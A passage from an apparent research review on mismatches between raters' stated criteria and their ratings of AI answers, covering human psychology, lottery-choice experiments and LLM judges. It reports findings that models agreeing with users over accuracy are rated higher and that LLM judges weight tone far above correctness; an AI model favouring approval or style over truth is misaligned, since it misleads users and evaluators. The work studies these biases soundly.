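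*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared a model given no special instructions with one told to put accuracy before agreement. On a test in which a user pushes back against answers, the model told to prioritize accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the other. Yet people who used the models for everyday tasks rated the more accurate one as less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy. The trust ratings suggest that people didn't notice it was more accurate. However, their tasks differed from the test, and the model's manner may have put them off.

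Raters can perceive two responses similarly and still disagree about which is better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates a rater's comparisons on individual attributes from the weight each attribute has in the overall choice. In a small study with seven people and 23 pairs of responses, pairs of raters agreed 92.3% of the time about which response had more of an attribute, but only 62.1% of the time about which was better overall. Differences in weights probably explain much of that gap. But high agreement doesn't prove that raters perceive the responses correctly, since a confident tone could mislead all seven in the same direction.

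### Trying to correct for an influence

A rater who knows that length sways her may still fail to remove its influence. In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction*, Wilson and Brekke (1994) argue that to correct a judgment successfully, a person must notice the unwanted influence, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust her judgment by the right amount.

The size of a bias is especially hard to know. Wegener and Petty argue in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (1995) that people correct according to their own theories of how something biases them. If their theory exaggerates the bias, they overcorrect. For example, suppose padding raises a rater's scores by 4 points but she thinks it raises them by 10. If she takes 10 points off each padded answer, she'll penalise padding by 6. Her ratings will then conflict with her verdict more than before,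 but in the opposite direction.

People may even correct for an influence that doesn't exist. The students who blamed the power saw for their low ratings had no chance to change them, but raising them to compensate would have introduced a bias. Most students who had seen the cold instructor blamed his accent for their dislike of him, so they might have made a different mistake and tried to correct how much they liked him while leaving their ratings of the accent alone.

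Correcting for a feature is even harder when it changes what the rater perceives. She may know that she misses errors in confident answers without knowing which answers contain them. If she marks down every confident answer, she'll penalise the accurate ones too. Checking the claims would be better, but it takes time.

When two answers differ only in length, raters can avoid much of this difficulty by reporting no preference. In ordinary pairs, they have to estimate how much of their preference comes from length rather than other differences. The theories of correction explain why these estimates could be too high or too low, but not how often raters of AI answers undercorrect or overcorrect.

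### Stating a rule to look good

Raters may also give insincere verdicts. Few people would want to tell a researcher that an answer deserves more credit for praising them, even if they believe it. If a rater privately thinks that pleasant answers deserve higher marks but says otherwise, her ratings follow her real standard and the researcher has recorded the wrong verdict.

Raters may prefer not to know about their biases or not to reveal them, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Nisbett and Wilson discuss experiments in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, but denied that the presence of others had affected them. They note that people may be highly motivated to deny that something so trivial influenced such an important moral choice. In most of their own experiments, they tried to avoid this problem by choosing topics that had little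 to do with self-esteem. Morris and colleagues likewise warn that their results may not carry over to social choices, where people may want to ignore or hide their biases.

The risk that raters answer insincerely probably depends on the feature. Admitting to liking flattery is much more embarrassing than admitting to liking long answers, so insincerity is a more likely explanation for a mismatch about flattery than for one about length.

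### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that a researcher could observe. The tests in the table are proposals, and they use length as the example.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The rater doesn't know that length sways her | Ask her how much length affected her choices, and ask a stranger who has seen only the choices | She denies the influence, and the stranger's estimate is at least as accurate as hers |
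| Length changes what she perceives | Ask which of two equally accurate answers is more accurate, then show her an independent fact-check | She says the longer one, and her preference for it fades after the fact-check |
| She tries to correct but misjudges the amount | Ask her to discount length, and compare its weight before and after | She knew about the influence, but its weight shrinks only partly or changes sign |
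| She stated the rule to look good | Ask some raters for verdicts under their names and others anonymously | Anonymous raters more often say that length should count, while length has the same weight in both groups' ratings |

A rater who is hiding an influence will deny it just as an unaware rater would. Paying raters for accurate reports could help separate the two, because it would give the rater who is hiding something a reason to admit it. The fact-check could also suggest to raters that the study is about accuracy, and they might then attend more to accuracy than they normally would.

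More than one explanation can apply to the same rater. She might not notice that length influences her ratings, partly because longer answers seem more factual to her, as they did to participants in PRISM. If her preference for longer answers shrinks by half after the fact-check, perceived accuracy explains about half of it, and the researcher still has to explain the rest.

### Do language models follow their stated criteria?

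When a language model does the rating, its stated criteria can be the ones a researcher writes into its instructions or the ones it gives when asked what should count. Most of the evidence concerns written instructions.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, told four language models to compare answers on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and then to state an overall preference. The correlation with the overall scores was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness and only 0.114 for conciseness. The researchers also altered one system's answers. Changing an important fact in each answer reduced the system's overall score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%.

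These instructions didn't rank the criteria, so a model that favoured style broke no explicit rule. Each model also supplied all of its own scores, so a halo effect may have inflated the correlations. The alterations also differed in extent, since sarcasm ran through the whole answer but the error affected one claim. Even so, a developer would be unlikely to deliberately choose a judge that gives so much more weight to tone than to truth.

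More explicit instructions don't necessarily solve the problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews work in which language models often relied on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests whether models follow the meaning of a scoring guide by reversing the numbers attached to its levels. If they did, the reversed scores, once converted back, would match the original scores as closely as a second set of ratings with the original guide would. In 35 combinations of model and test set, the converted scores never matched more closely than the second set, and every model was affected by the reversal to some degree. Larger models weren't always less affected. One with 122 billion parameters did worse than a related model with 27 billion on four of the five test sets.

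Cao and colleagues studied how language models get from comparing responses on individual criteria to choosing a winner. They had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes and separately choose the better response in each pair. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, although all 19 rated the second as more specific. The weight each model gave to the attributes was highly consistent across different samples of pairs but differed between models. One model weighted following instructions more heavily than correctness, and another weighted empathy more heavily than correctness.

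These results suggest that language models often disagree because they weight attributes differently. But perception matters more for some attributes, such as factual accuracy, on which the models agreed only 64.2% of the time when they chose different winners.

Cao and colleagues also tried to change the weights by naming six important attributes in the instructions. This led one model to match the reference choices more often, but moved its weights further from those that best predicted the reference choices. The instructions changed the model's decisions without giving the researchers control over its weights.

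Models can report how much weight they give different features moderately well in some settings. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. The weights each character gave to five features were chosen at random, so the models could not use common sense to guess whether Macbeth wanted high or low ceilings. The training examples showed the characters' choices but not their weights.

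The researchers then used new choices to estimate the weights each model was using, and asked the model to report those weights in separate conversations. The correlations between reported and estimated weights were 0.54 and 0.50 for the two models. Before the models had learned the characters' preferences, their reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with these weights. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, and also improved the models' reports about characters whose preferences they had never been trained on. Learning to make the choices may also have taught the models to describe those choices accurately, so Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models find their weights by introspection.

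This evidence is about reported influence, not relevance verdicts, because nobody asked whether ceiling height should matter. The models also chose between options with a few listed attributes, much like the homes in the human studies. Their reports may be less accurate when they judge ordinary text, where nobody has listed length and tone as attributes.

Using one model to check another's description of itself may be unreliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour. Ratings by language models tended to agree with the self-descriptions, but human ratings of the same samples did not. The language models' verbosity ratings were also more closely correlated with response length (0.87) than human ratings were (0.44). Pairs of answers that differ only in length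 are a more direct test of a model's claim to ignore length.

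## What do people do when shown that their choices break their own rules?

A researcher who finds a mismatch can show it to the rater, who might change her ratings, change her mind about the feature or leave both alone. Economists have studied this kind of reconsideration in people choosing between lotteries, to learn whether someone who breaks a rule of consistent choice has made a mistake or doesn't accept the rule. Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory behind these rules, broke one himself and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error" by reversing one of his preferences.

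### Accepting a rule, breaking it and looking again

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck tested 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, in three steps. They first asked participants which rules they wanted their choices to follow. They drew each rule with coloured circles that stood for undisclosed lotteries paying between $0 and $30. For each rule, participants chose either to have it applied for them or to decide themselves. The instructions told them to select a rule only if it would always give them their favourite option. The researchers paid each participant for one randomly drawn decision from the session, so these answers could affect their pay.

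One of the six rules was the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Someone who follows it and picks the black lottery from black, gray and white will also pick black when only black and gray are available.

In the second step, participants made 33 choices between actual lotteries, which the researchers had selected because such lotteries tend to make people break the rules. In one case, black offered a 20% chance of $10, gray a 40% chance of $6 and white a 20% chance of $7. White is worse than black, since it offers a smaller prize with the same probability, but it can make black look attractive by comparison. A person may therefore choose black from all three lotteries but gray when white is missing, which breaks the rule.

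In the third step, participants who had accepted a rule and then broken it saw the rule beside their choices, with an explanation of how the rule would have led to a different choice. Participants saw six of these screens on average. They could drop the rule, change their lottery choices, do both or do nothing, and the revised decisions could also determine their pay. Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding the rule and the choices.

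Before making any lottery choices, 82% to 90% of participants had accepted each rule. But people who accepted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

In 468 cases, participants broke a rule they had accepted. They changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of these cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. The table shows how much this varied between rules. Its rows don't add up to 100% because some participants changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices but still broke the rule.

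| Rule | Accepted the rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way when the same pair returns | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an option you didn't choose makes no difference | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
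| Branch independence: changing a part that both lotteries share makes no difference | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third one makes no difference | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: choose the lottery with the better chance of reaching any given amount | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Dominance was the most popular rule, but participants were the least likely to correct their choices when they broke it. In one question, lottery A had an 85% chance of paying $9.75, a 5% chance of paying $9 and a 10% chance of paying $1.25. Lottery B had a 90% chance of paying $9.75, a 5% chance of paying $1.50 and a 5% chance of paying $1.25. For every amount, B gave at least as high a chance of winning that much or more, but 59 people who had accepted the dominance rule chose A, and 27 of them kept both the rule and the choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that the three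 rules for which participants corrected their choices least often all involve mixtures of lotteries, so participants may not have understood why their choices broke them.

Some participants may also have been tired. They left 31% of conflicts in place at their first opportunity to revise a rule's violations and 40% at their last, although this difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves. They accepted more rules, faced more conflicts, and left 33% in place at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Leaving a conflict in place is therefore weak evidence that someone has considered it and is happy with both answers.

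### Catching people who agree to anything

A participant might accept all six rules because they come from a researcher and look scientific. To detect this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included six decoy rules, each the opposite of a real one. Under the decoy for transitivity, someone who chose A over B and B over C would have to choose C over A. The researchers also added six meaningless rules to make the opposites harder to notice. On average, 11% of participants accepted each decoy.

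Nielsen and Rehbeck report in the appendix to *When Choices Are Mistakes* that 60.0% of participants accepted all six real rules and 64.5% accepted no decoys. Only 39.1% did both, but another 29.1% were one answer away, having either accepted one decoy or left out one real rule. One participant accepted all twelve rules, real and decoy. So most people did not agree to everything, though many gave at least one answer that is hard to defend.

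Participants who broke a decoy they had accepted changed their lottery choices to fit it in 20% of cases and dropped it in 35%, whereas with the real rules they were much more likely to change their choices than to drop the rule. When people had accepted both a rule and its opposite, the decoy, the researchers showed them the two together. Of those who dropped just one, more than 89% dropped the decoy.

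However, decoys may make the real rules seem more attractive by contrast. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues raised this concern in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) and ran a similar experiment without decoys at the University of Bonn. Acceptance of their four rules averaged 61%, ranging from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. They also explained the rules differently and called them "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules", so we can't tell how much of the lower acceptance was due to removing the decoys.

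### Does the result replicate?

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) rechecked Nielsen and Rehbeck's results as part of a replication event in Grenoble. They got the same results from the original data and code, but disagreed with some of the statistical methods. The original analysis treated repeated decisions by one person as independent, and gave more weight to rules that participants had more chances to break.

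After correcting for this as far as the data allowed, Bayle and colleagues still found that people preferred every real rule to its opposite, and that accepting a rule didn't make people less likely to break it. But the finding that people changed their choices more often to fit a real rule than a decoy held for only two of the six rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

Bayle and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence people see violations of the other four rules as mistakes. This seems too strong for the consistency rule. Participants corrected 79% of their violations of it, but few people accepted its decoy, so there were only seven decoy violations for comparison. Bayle and colleagues say this rule needs a larger sample. The evidence is clearer for independence, which Nielsen and Rehbeck tested again online with 500 people. Participants changed their lottery choices in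 31% of cases where they had broken the independence rule, and in 31% of cases where they had broken its opposite.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans recruited online. Of these, 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite, the decoy, so at least 29% accepted both. On average, people who had accepted and broken the real rule corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the decoy. The same measure gave 71% and 17% in the original laboratory study. Online participants therefore also corrected a larger share of violations for the real rule than for the decoy, but they left most violations uncorrected. Many of them may have been inattentive or may not have understood the rules.

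### Reconsidering retirement investments

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices rather than evaluate abstract rules. The choices would determine how much the students could spend each year in retirement. The students faced essentially the same choice in different forms. For example, one screen showed an investment as two successive gambles, each with 50% chances, while another showed the combined 25% chances. Under one of the rules, a person should choose the same investment on both screens.

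The researchers then showed students pairs of their earlier choices and asked whether it made sense to choose the same investment in both. A student who said yes could decide which choice to keep. She could also change her mind and leave both choices as they were, or switch both.

Benjamin and colleagues focus on 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. These students revised 46.0% of their inconsistent choices to make them consistent. They made 22.4% of the possible inconsistent choices at the start and 8.4% by the end of the second session. Some inconsistencies came back between the sessions, but students began the second session with fewer than at the start of the first. This was true even of students who saw different amounts of money in the second session, so they were probably not just remembering their answers.

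The exception was a rule that an investor's later choices should not depend on whether the investor had earlier given up a safe option. The inconsistency rate for this rule was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues name this exception differently in their introduction, but these figures come from their detailed results. Some students may have had a lasting reason to treat the two situations differently.

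Students also explained their revisions by choosing from a list of reasons. They said 45.7% of the time that the first choice was a mistake, and 38.4% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret both answers as support for the rules. But the second answer could also mean the experiment gave students a new preference rather than helping them express one they already had. When students kept inconsistent choices, they said 56.8% of the time that the situations were different enough to justify them, and 24.9% of the time that some of the options were equally good.

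### People who keep their violations

This research goes back at least to MacCrimmon (1968), who gave people choices in which they were likely to break the rules, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. According to Bayle and colleagues, MacCrimmon's early work suggested that people found transitivity convincing and wanted to correct violations of it. Savage's independence rule has been harder to defend.

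In one of Nielsen and Rehbeck's questions, participants chose between $10 for certain and an 80% chance of $13.50, and later between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. The second pair offers the same prizes at a quarter of the original chances, so someone who follows the independence rule and takes the certain $10 will also take the 25% chance of $10. But a person may take the $10 because it is certain, then prefer the larger prize when both options are risky. Of the 37 people who accepted the rule and broke it here, 21 left the conflict in place, 11 changed their choices to fit the rule and 4 dropped the rule.

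Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave people arguments for and against their choices in similar problems, and Nielsen and Rehbeck report that few revised them. That study had only 29 participants and used hypothetical choices. Humphrey and Kruse studied the question again in 2024, this time to modern experimental standards, and Herweg and colleagues report that people again often kept choices that broke the rule. Participants in both studies saw arguments about the particular choice, including reasons for breaking the rule, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw a general rule they had already accepted. Someone may accept a general rule without having considered a case in which she wants to make an exception.

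Herweg and colleagues used lotteries in which following a rule could lead to regret, which gave participants a reason to make exceptions. For example, someone who chose the lottery with better overall chances might receive nothing when the other lottery would have paid €30. Participants could also review all their relevant choices, including those that followed the rules. Among the violations with a clear interpretation, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. A violation counted as intentional if the person still broke the rule after a chance to revise and did not accept the rule.

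This result seems to contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck's because the two studies count different people. Herweg and colleagues' intentional group includes people who never accepted the rule. Their choices may show that the rule is a poor standard to apply to everyone, but they were not breaking a rule of their own. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had accepted a rule and then broken it, which is closer to a rater whose ratings conflict with her relevance verdict.

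### Pressure to conform

People may revise their choices because they think the researcher wants them to. Showing a participant that her answers conflict, however politely, suggests that something is wrong. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that this problem affects every method that helps people see how they have broken a rule.

Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to reduce the pressure by letting participants drop the rule, change the choice or do nothing. Benjamin and colleagues also offered every possible combination of choices. Before the investment questions, they asked students whether they could imagine preferring one prize to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, partly to make such preferences seem acceptable. More than half the returning students said they could.

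About half of the pairs that Benjamin and colleagues asked students to reconsider were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9% of these, so being asked to look again rarely made them revise their answers. But the screens for inconsistent pairs showed students that they had chosen different options in the two questions. Students may have felt pressure to make those answers match that they didn't feel with the consistent pairs.

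Students rarely said they had revised a choice to please the researchers (at most 2.9% of the time). This gives only limited reassurance, because a student who wanted to please the researchers might not admit it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's decoys test for a tendency to obey any rule, since participants saw the same kind of screen whether they had broken a real rule or its opposite. If they were only being obedient, they should have changed their choices about equally often in both cases, but for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity they clearly did not. However, a participant who wants to look sensible has a reason to conform only to sensible rules, so the decoys can't exclude that motive. In the online study, people changed their choices just as often for independence as for its opposite, so at least some of those revisions probably had little to do with the merits of the rule.

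### What carries over to ratings of AI responses

None of these experiments involved AI responses, but a researcher could use the same sequence with raters. She would ask for their relevance verdicts, collect their ratings, show them any conflicts and let them revise the verdict, the ratings, both or neither. She could also ask them to reconsider some ratings that already agree with their verdicts, to see how often they change their answers merely because someone asks. Raters who call length irrelevant may not reward it any less, since people who accepted a rule were no better at following it in the experiments by Nielsen and Rehbeck, Bayle and colleagues, and Herweg and colleagues.

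The decoys would need more thought. Almost nobody would defend the opposite of transitivity on reflection, but a reasonable person might well think that longer answers deserve extra credit. A better decoy would be a question about a feature nobody has a reason to care about, such as whether the first letter of an answer comes early in the alphabet. A rater who says this should affect her choice is probably not reading the questions carefully. This check would be especially useful with raters recruited online, because many online participants accepted the opposite of a rule.

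The main difficulty is that the lottery rules are exact, while "tone should not matter" is vague. Two choices are enough to show that someone has broken the rule about irrelevant alternatives. But if a rater prefers a warm answer to a neutral one, she can usually point to some other difference that justified her choice. She may also disagree with the researcher about what tone includes, such as whether an apology is part of an answer's tone or its content. When she sees the conflict, she might say she only meant that excessive warmth should not matter. She would then appear to have kept her verdict, although she had narrowed it.

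A computer can't apply a rater's verdict that "tone should not matter" for her, as it could apply a lottery rule. The verdict rules out one reason for choosing an answer but doesn't determine which answer to choose.

The researcher could make the test more exact by writing two answers with different content, A and B, each in a warm and a neutral version that make the same claims. The rater would first choose between warm A and neutral B, and later between neutral A and warm B. If she chooses A the first time and B the second, her choice has followed the tone, since the content of each answer stayed the same. The researcher could show her both choices on one screen, which would be easier to understand than a statistical estimate of how much tone affects her ratings. This matters because Bayle and colleagues suspect that people often fail to correct violations of complicated rules because they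 don't recognise them.

A single reversal could still be an accident. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave participants two pairs of lotteries, with the lotteries in each pair nearly equal in appeal, and asked them to choose from each pair twice. Among people who had accepted the consistency rule, about 20% reversed their choice for one pair and 35% for the other. So the researcher would need several sets of answers, and would have to repeat some pairs without changing the tone to see how often the rater reverses her choice anyway.

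## Does the verdict change with how the question is put?

By repeating the same pairs of answers, a researcher can measure how often a rater reverses her ratings by accident. But her verdict on whether a feature should count could also reverse if the question is worded differently. Suppose one reply to a business plan opens by calling the plan thoughtful, and another gives the same advice without the compliment. A researcher asks the rater whether warmth should count when she chooses between replies, and she says yes. If the researcher had asked about flattery instead, she would have said no. In 100 such pairs, she picks the reply with the compliment 70 times. These choices are consistent with her verdict on warmth but not with the one she would have given on flattery, so whether the researcher finds a mismatch depends on which word the question used.

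If raters' verdicts on which features should influence their approval often changed with the tone of the question, those verdicts could not serve as a neutral check. They would be no better than ratings that change with the tone of an answer.

### When a new wording is a new question

Different answers to differently worded questions don't always indicate instability. "Flattery" usually means excessive or insincere praise, so a rater can consistently want warmth to count and flattery not to, as long as she thinks some replies are warm without being flattering. She contradicts herself only if she would let the compliment about the business plan count when someone calls it warm but not when someone calls it flattering.

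Suppose a rater is comparing two replies to a plan, one of which contains a compliment. If the researcher calls the compliment "flattery", the rater may infer that the plan was poor and the praise undeserved. She would then be judging a different case, in which a reply praises a bad plan. To prevent this, the researcher can show all the raters the plan and both replies, with the compliment underlined, then ask half of them whether "this warm sentence" should affect their choice and the other half whether "this flattering sentence" should. Since both groups see the same facts, a difference between their answers would mostly be an effect of wording.

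She could ask another group about "the underlined sentence" and then ask what they would call it. Some raters may be sure that flattery shouldn't count but unsure whether this sentence is flattery.

Other wordings are logically equivalent. In a choice between two answers, for example, rewarding length is the same as penalizing brevity. A rater who accepts one and rejects the other can't point to a difference in content.

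The best-known evidence that wording changes people's answers comes from opinion polling. In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, some Americans were asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others were asked whether it should forbid them. Among those with an opinion, about 75% would not allow the speeches, but only about 54% would forbid them. Someone with no strong feelings might say no to both questions because she sees no good reason for the government to do either.

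A rater who is only mildly uneasy about length may say no both when asked whether people should be allowed to favour an answer for its length and when asked whether they should be forbidden to. A mismatch depends on what a rater permits, so her preference for long answers would count as one under the first question but not under the second. A researcher who asks only one of the questions could therefore get the wrong result for every rater who is mildly uneasy.

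### Changing how the choices look

In their Bonn lottery experiment, Herweg and colleagues also tested whether layout matters. For 122 participants, each pair of lotteries appeared as a table with a column for each range of winning numbers, which made it easy to see what both lotteries would pay if, say, number 90 came up. Another 115 participants read the same information as two separate lists. Earlier experiments had suggested that the prospect of regret influences people less when they read lists. Herweg and colleagues found no systematic differences between the two groups in their choices or revisions. In the 2024 version of the paper, they also report that the groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the rules at the end.

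Another 112 participants saw only the amounts and their probabilities, listed from the smallest amount to the largest. None of them broke the dominance rule, because it was obvious which lottery was better, whereas 52% of participants had broken it at least once under the first two layouts. Violations of transitivity rose from 28% to 45%. These effects are large, but the new layout changed more than the appearance of the lotteries. It also left out which numbers won which prizes, and someone who wants to avoid regret needs that information to know when one lottery would pay and the other would not.

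This layout had much less effect on whether people stood by their violations. For the three remaining rules, 71% to 87% of violations with a clear interpretation were intentional, compared with 73% to 91% under the first two layouts.

These results offer only limited reassurance that verdicts don't depend on how the question is put, because the researchers varied how the lotteries looked but not how they described the rules. Participants also first decided on each rule before seeing any lotteries, so the layout could not have affected that decision. The description of a rule may matter more. It could be one reason fewer people accepted the rules in Bonn than in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. A proper test would randomly assign people to different descriptions of the same rule.

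In 90% of cases, participants in Bonn kept their first decision about a rule after reviewing their choices. The exceptions were concentrated among those who ended up rejecting a rule and breaking it. In 29% of these cases, the person had accepted the rule at first, whereas only 3% of those who corrected a mistake had changed their decision about the rule. People who dropped a rule may have learned from their own choices that it was a bad one, or they may have preferred dropping it to admitting a mistake.

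### Choosing a standard to suit the winner

Research on hiring gives a reason to take the less flattering explanation seriously. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen had participants assess an applicant for police chief who was either a man or a woman, and either streetwise or well educated. Participants treated whichever background the man had as more important for the job, though they did not see men and women as having different strengths. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, participants adjusted the criteria in favour of the woman. In another experiment, participants were asked to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared.

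Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, reported six studies of the same tendency, in which participants justified a biased choice by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. The studies covered hiring and college admissions, gender and race, and people who favoured their own group as well as people who favoured another. Norton and colleagues argue that justifying choices this way lets people appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others.

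An evaluator who says that grades matter most may always have thought so. Researchers can detect the bias by giving the better grades to one candidate for some evaluators and to the other candidate for the rest, then checking whether each group decides that its favourite's strength matters most. Such studies therefore reveal little about individuals. Axt (2018), in *The Judgment Bias Task*, points out that many experiments on bias can't measure how strongly each participant is biased, partly because they collect a single response from each person and compare different groups. He cites as an example the work by Norton and colleagues, in which participants chose between two fictional college applicants.

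A rater with a favourite AI system could behave like these evaluators if she knew which system had written each answer. She might say that length shows care when her favourite writes the longer answer, and that brevity shows respect for the reader when it writes the shorter one. If a researcher asked for her verdict after each choice, the two would always match. The researcher should therefore ask for the verdict before the rater knows which answer it would favour.

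Committing to a standard beforehand doesn't always help. In the lottery experiments, people who had accepted a rule were no better at following it. The hiring result probably differed because an evaluator can easily see whether an applicant is well educated, while a participant may not notice that two lottery choices break a rule. Commitment also works only against biases that change the standard. A rater who has committed to judging by accuracy alone will still favour confident answers if they seem more accurate to her. If she has committed to something as vague as "quality", she can decide later what it means.

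### Asking again on another day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to allocate kidneys in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six of those pairs appeared in every session. Thirty people took part in the first study and 82 in the second, where each of the six pairs appeared twice per session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled their features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

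The stability score is the share of times a person chose the patient they picked more often. A person who never switched scores 100%. Someone who made 20 choices by coin flip would score about 59% on average, so 59% is effectively the bottom of the scale.

In the second study, each of the three easy pairs had an average stability of at least 99%. For example, nearly everyone consistently gave the kidney to a patient who had waited seven years rather than one who had waited one year and was very obese. The three hard pairs averaged between 86% and 88%. In one of them, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one elderly dependant, but had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. Participants chose A 63% of the time, and on average each participant made their own more frequent choice 86% of the time.

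Misclicks are unlikely to explain the changes, because the second study asked participants to confirm every choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues found that answers changed more often for pairs that participants considered difficult and for pairs that took longer to answer. They also fitted statistical models to each participant's choices in different sessions, and the models' predictions differed significantly. Participants may therefore have changed how they weighed the features between sessions. Some of the changes may instead reflect the new order of patients and features, although the order of survey items had no clear effect in PRISM.

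These participants repeated their choices between patients every few days, but nobody repeatedly asked them for a verdict on whether a feature such as elderly dependants should count. Verdicts could be more stable than choices, because a general question has fewer details to weigh, or less stable, because it leaves people to imagine the details. A verdict that accuracy should count is probably as stable as the easy kidney choices, while verdicts about length or tone may be more like the hard ones.

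Instability as high as that on the hard pairs would create apparent mismatches between raters' verdicts and their ratings. Suppose 100 raters think that length should count, and their ratings reward it, but each of them gives the opposite verdict 14% of the time. Asking them once would produce about 14 mismatches, and asking again on another day would produce about as many, mostly among different people. If the researcher asked on three occasions and took each person's majority answer, there would be about five mismatches. This assumes that the answers are independent. A rater who remembers and repeats her first answer would seem more settled than she is.

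### Is there a view behind the answer?

A rater whose answers change may have a weak view, several conflicting considerations or no view at all. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response to rating tasks. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but has to answer anyway. A constructed preference is one the rater puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a confusing task. A genuine preference expresses a real attitude, which may not be fully settled.

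The first category goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated little with their answers to the same questions at another time. Ghafouri and colleagues also cite survey research in which the distribution of answers shifted dramatically once people could say "I don't know".

They propose four tests to tell the categories apart:

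- Temporal consistency: does the person rate the same item similarly at different times?
- Framing consistency: does she rate items with the same meaning but different wording similarly?
- Order consistency: does her preference stay the same when the order changes?
- Cross-item consistency: does she take similar positions on different items that involve the same value?

To try the first test, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM participants who had rated the same answer to the same request more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases and sorted them into the four categories.

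| Kind of response | Example from PRISM | Scores from the same person | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A routine greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | An answer that only repeats the request | 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 | 1 |

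The neutral answer about Kanye is similar to the compliment in the business reply. A participant could see the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another, and rate it accordingly.

The table doesn't show how common each kind of response is in PRISM, because the researchers selected cases where the scores disagreed. They also distinguished non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by content, calling an inconsistency a non-attitude if the answer gave people nothing to have a view about. Their finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from that definition. Some of the variation may also simply reflect what each answer was compared with, since PRISM participants rated several opening answers side by side. The same greeting may look better beside three poor answers than beside three good ones.

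Ghafouri and colleagues tested framing consistency with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system would be, from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar requests and judged that three of the pairs had the same meaning. In 71% of 281 comparisons within these three pairs, a person's two scores were no more than 15 points apart, but in 17% they differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring the alarms, and 0 to a request about maximising the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. The researchers treat the two requests as identical in substance, but someone who read quickly might have taken the second for an engineering question, which would make the inconsistency a failure of attention or knowledge. In a small additional survey with minimal changes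 of wording, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores.

Inconsistent ratings mattered more in PluriHarms because the errors leaned towards lower harm ratings instead of cancelling out. People with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the others. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's judgment of whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the researchers could not have screened these raters out in advance. Inattention did not fully explain it either, because inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks.

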